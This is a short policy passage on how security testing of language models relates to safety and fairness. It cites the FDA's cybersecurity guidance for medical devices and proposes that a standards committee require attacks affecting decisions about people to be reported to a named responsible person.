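The evidence is strongest for joint testing, and it includes the experiments on differential privacy and small groups. Axios reports that researchers and ethical hackers already include safety concerns in their security tests. Qi and colleagues say testers should state what kind of attacker they assume, because early tests of language models rarely used the attacks that security researchers study.

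Each of these arrangements can fail if taking part is optional, as happened with medical devices. Federal rules already required American manufacturers to manage safety risks, and that process was suitable for dealing with attackers too, but nobody had explicitly told manufacturers to include them. Qi and colleagues report that the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022.

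A security standard could avoid the opposite mistake by requiring security teams to report any attack that has changed decisions about people to a named person responsible for those decisions. That person would have to record what the organisation did for the people affected. SC 27 or JTC 21 could add this requirement without taking on the whole subject of fairness.
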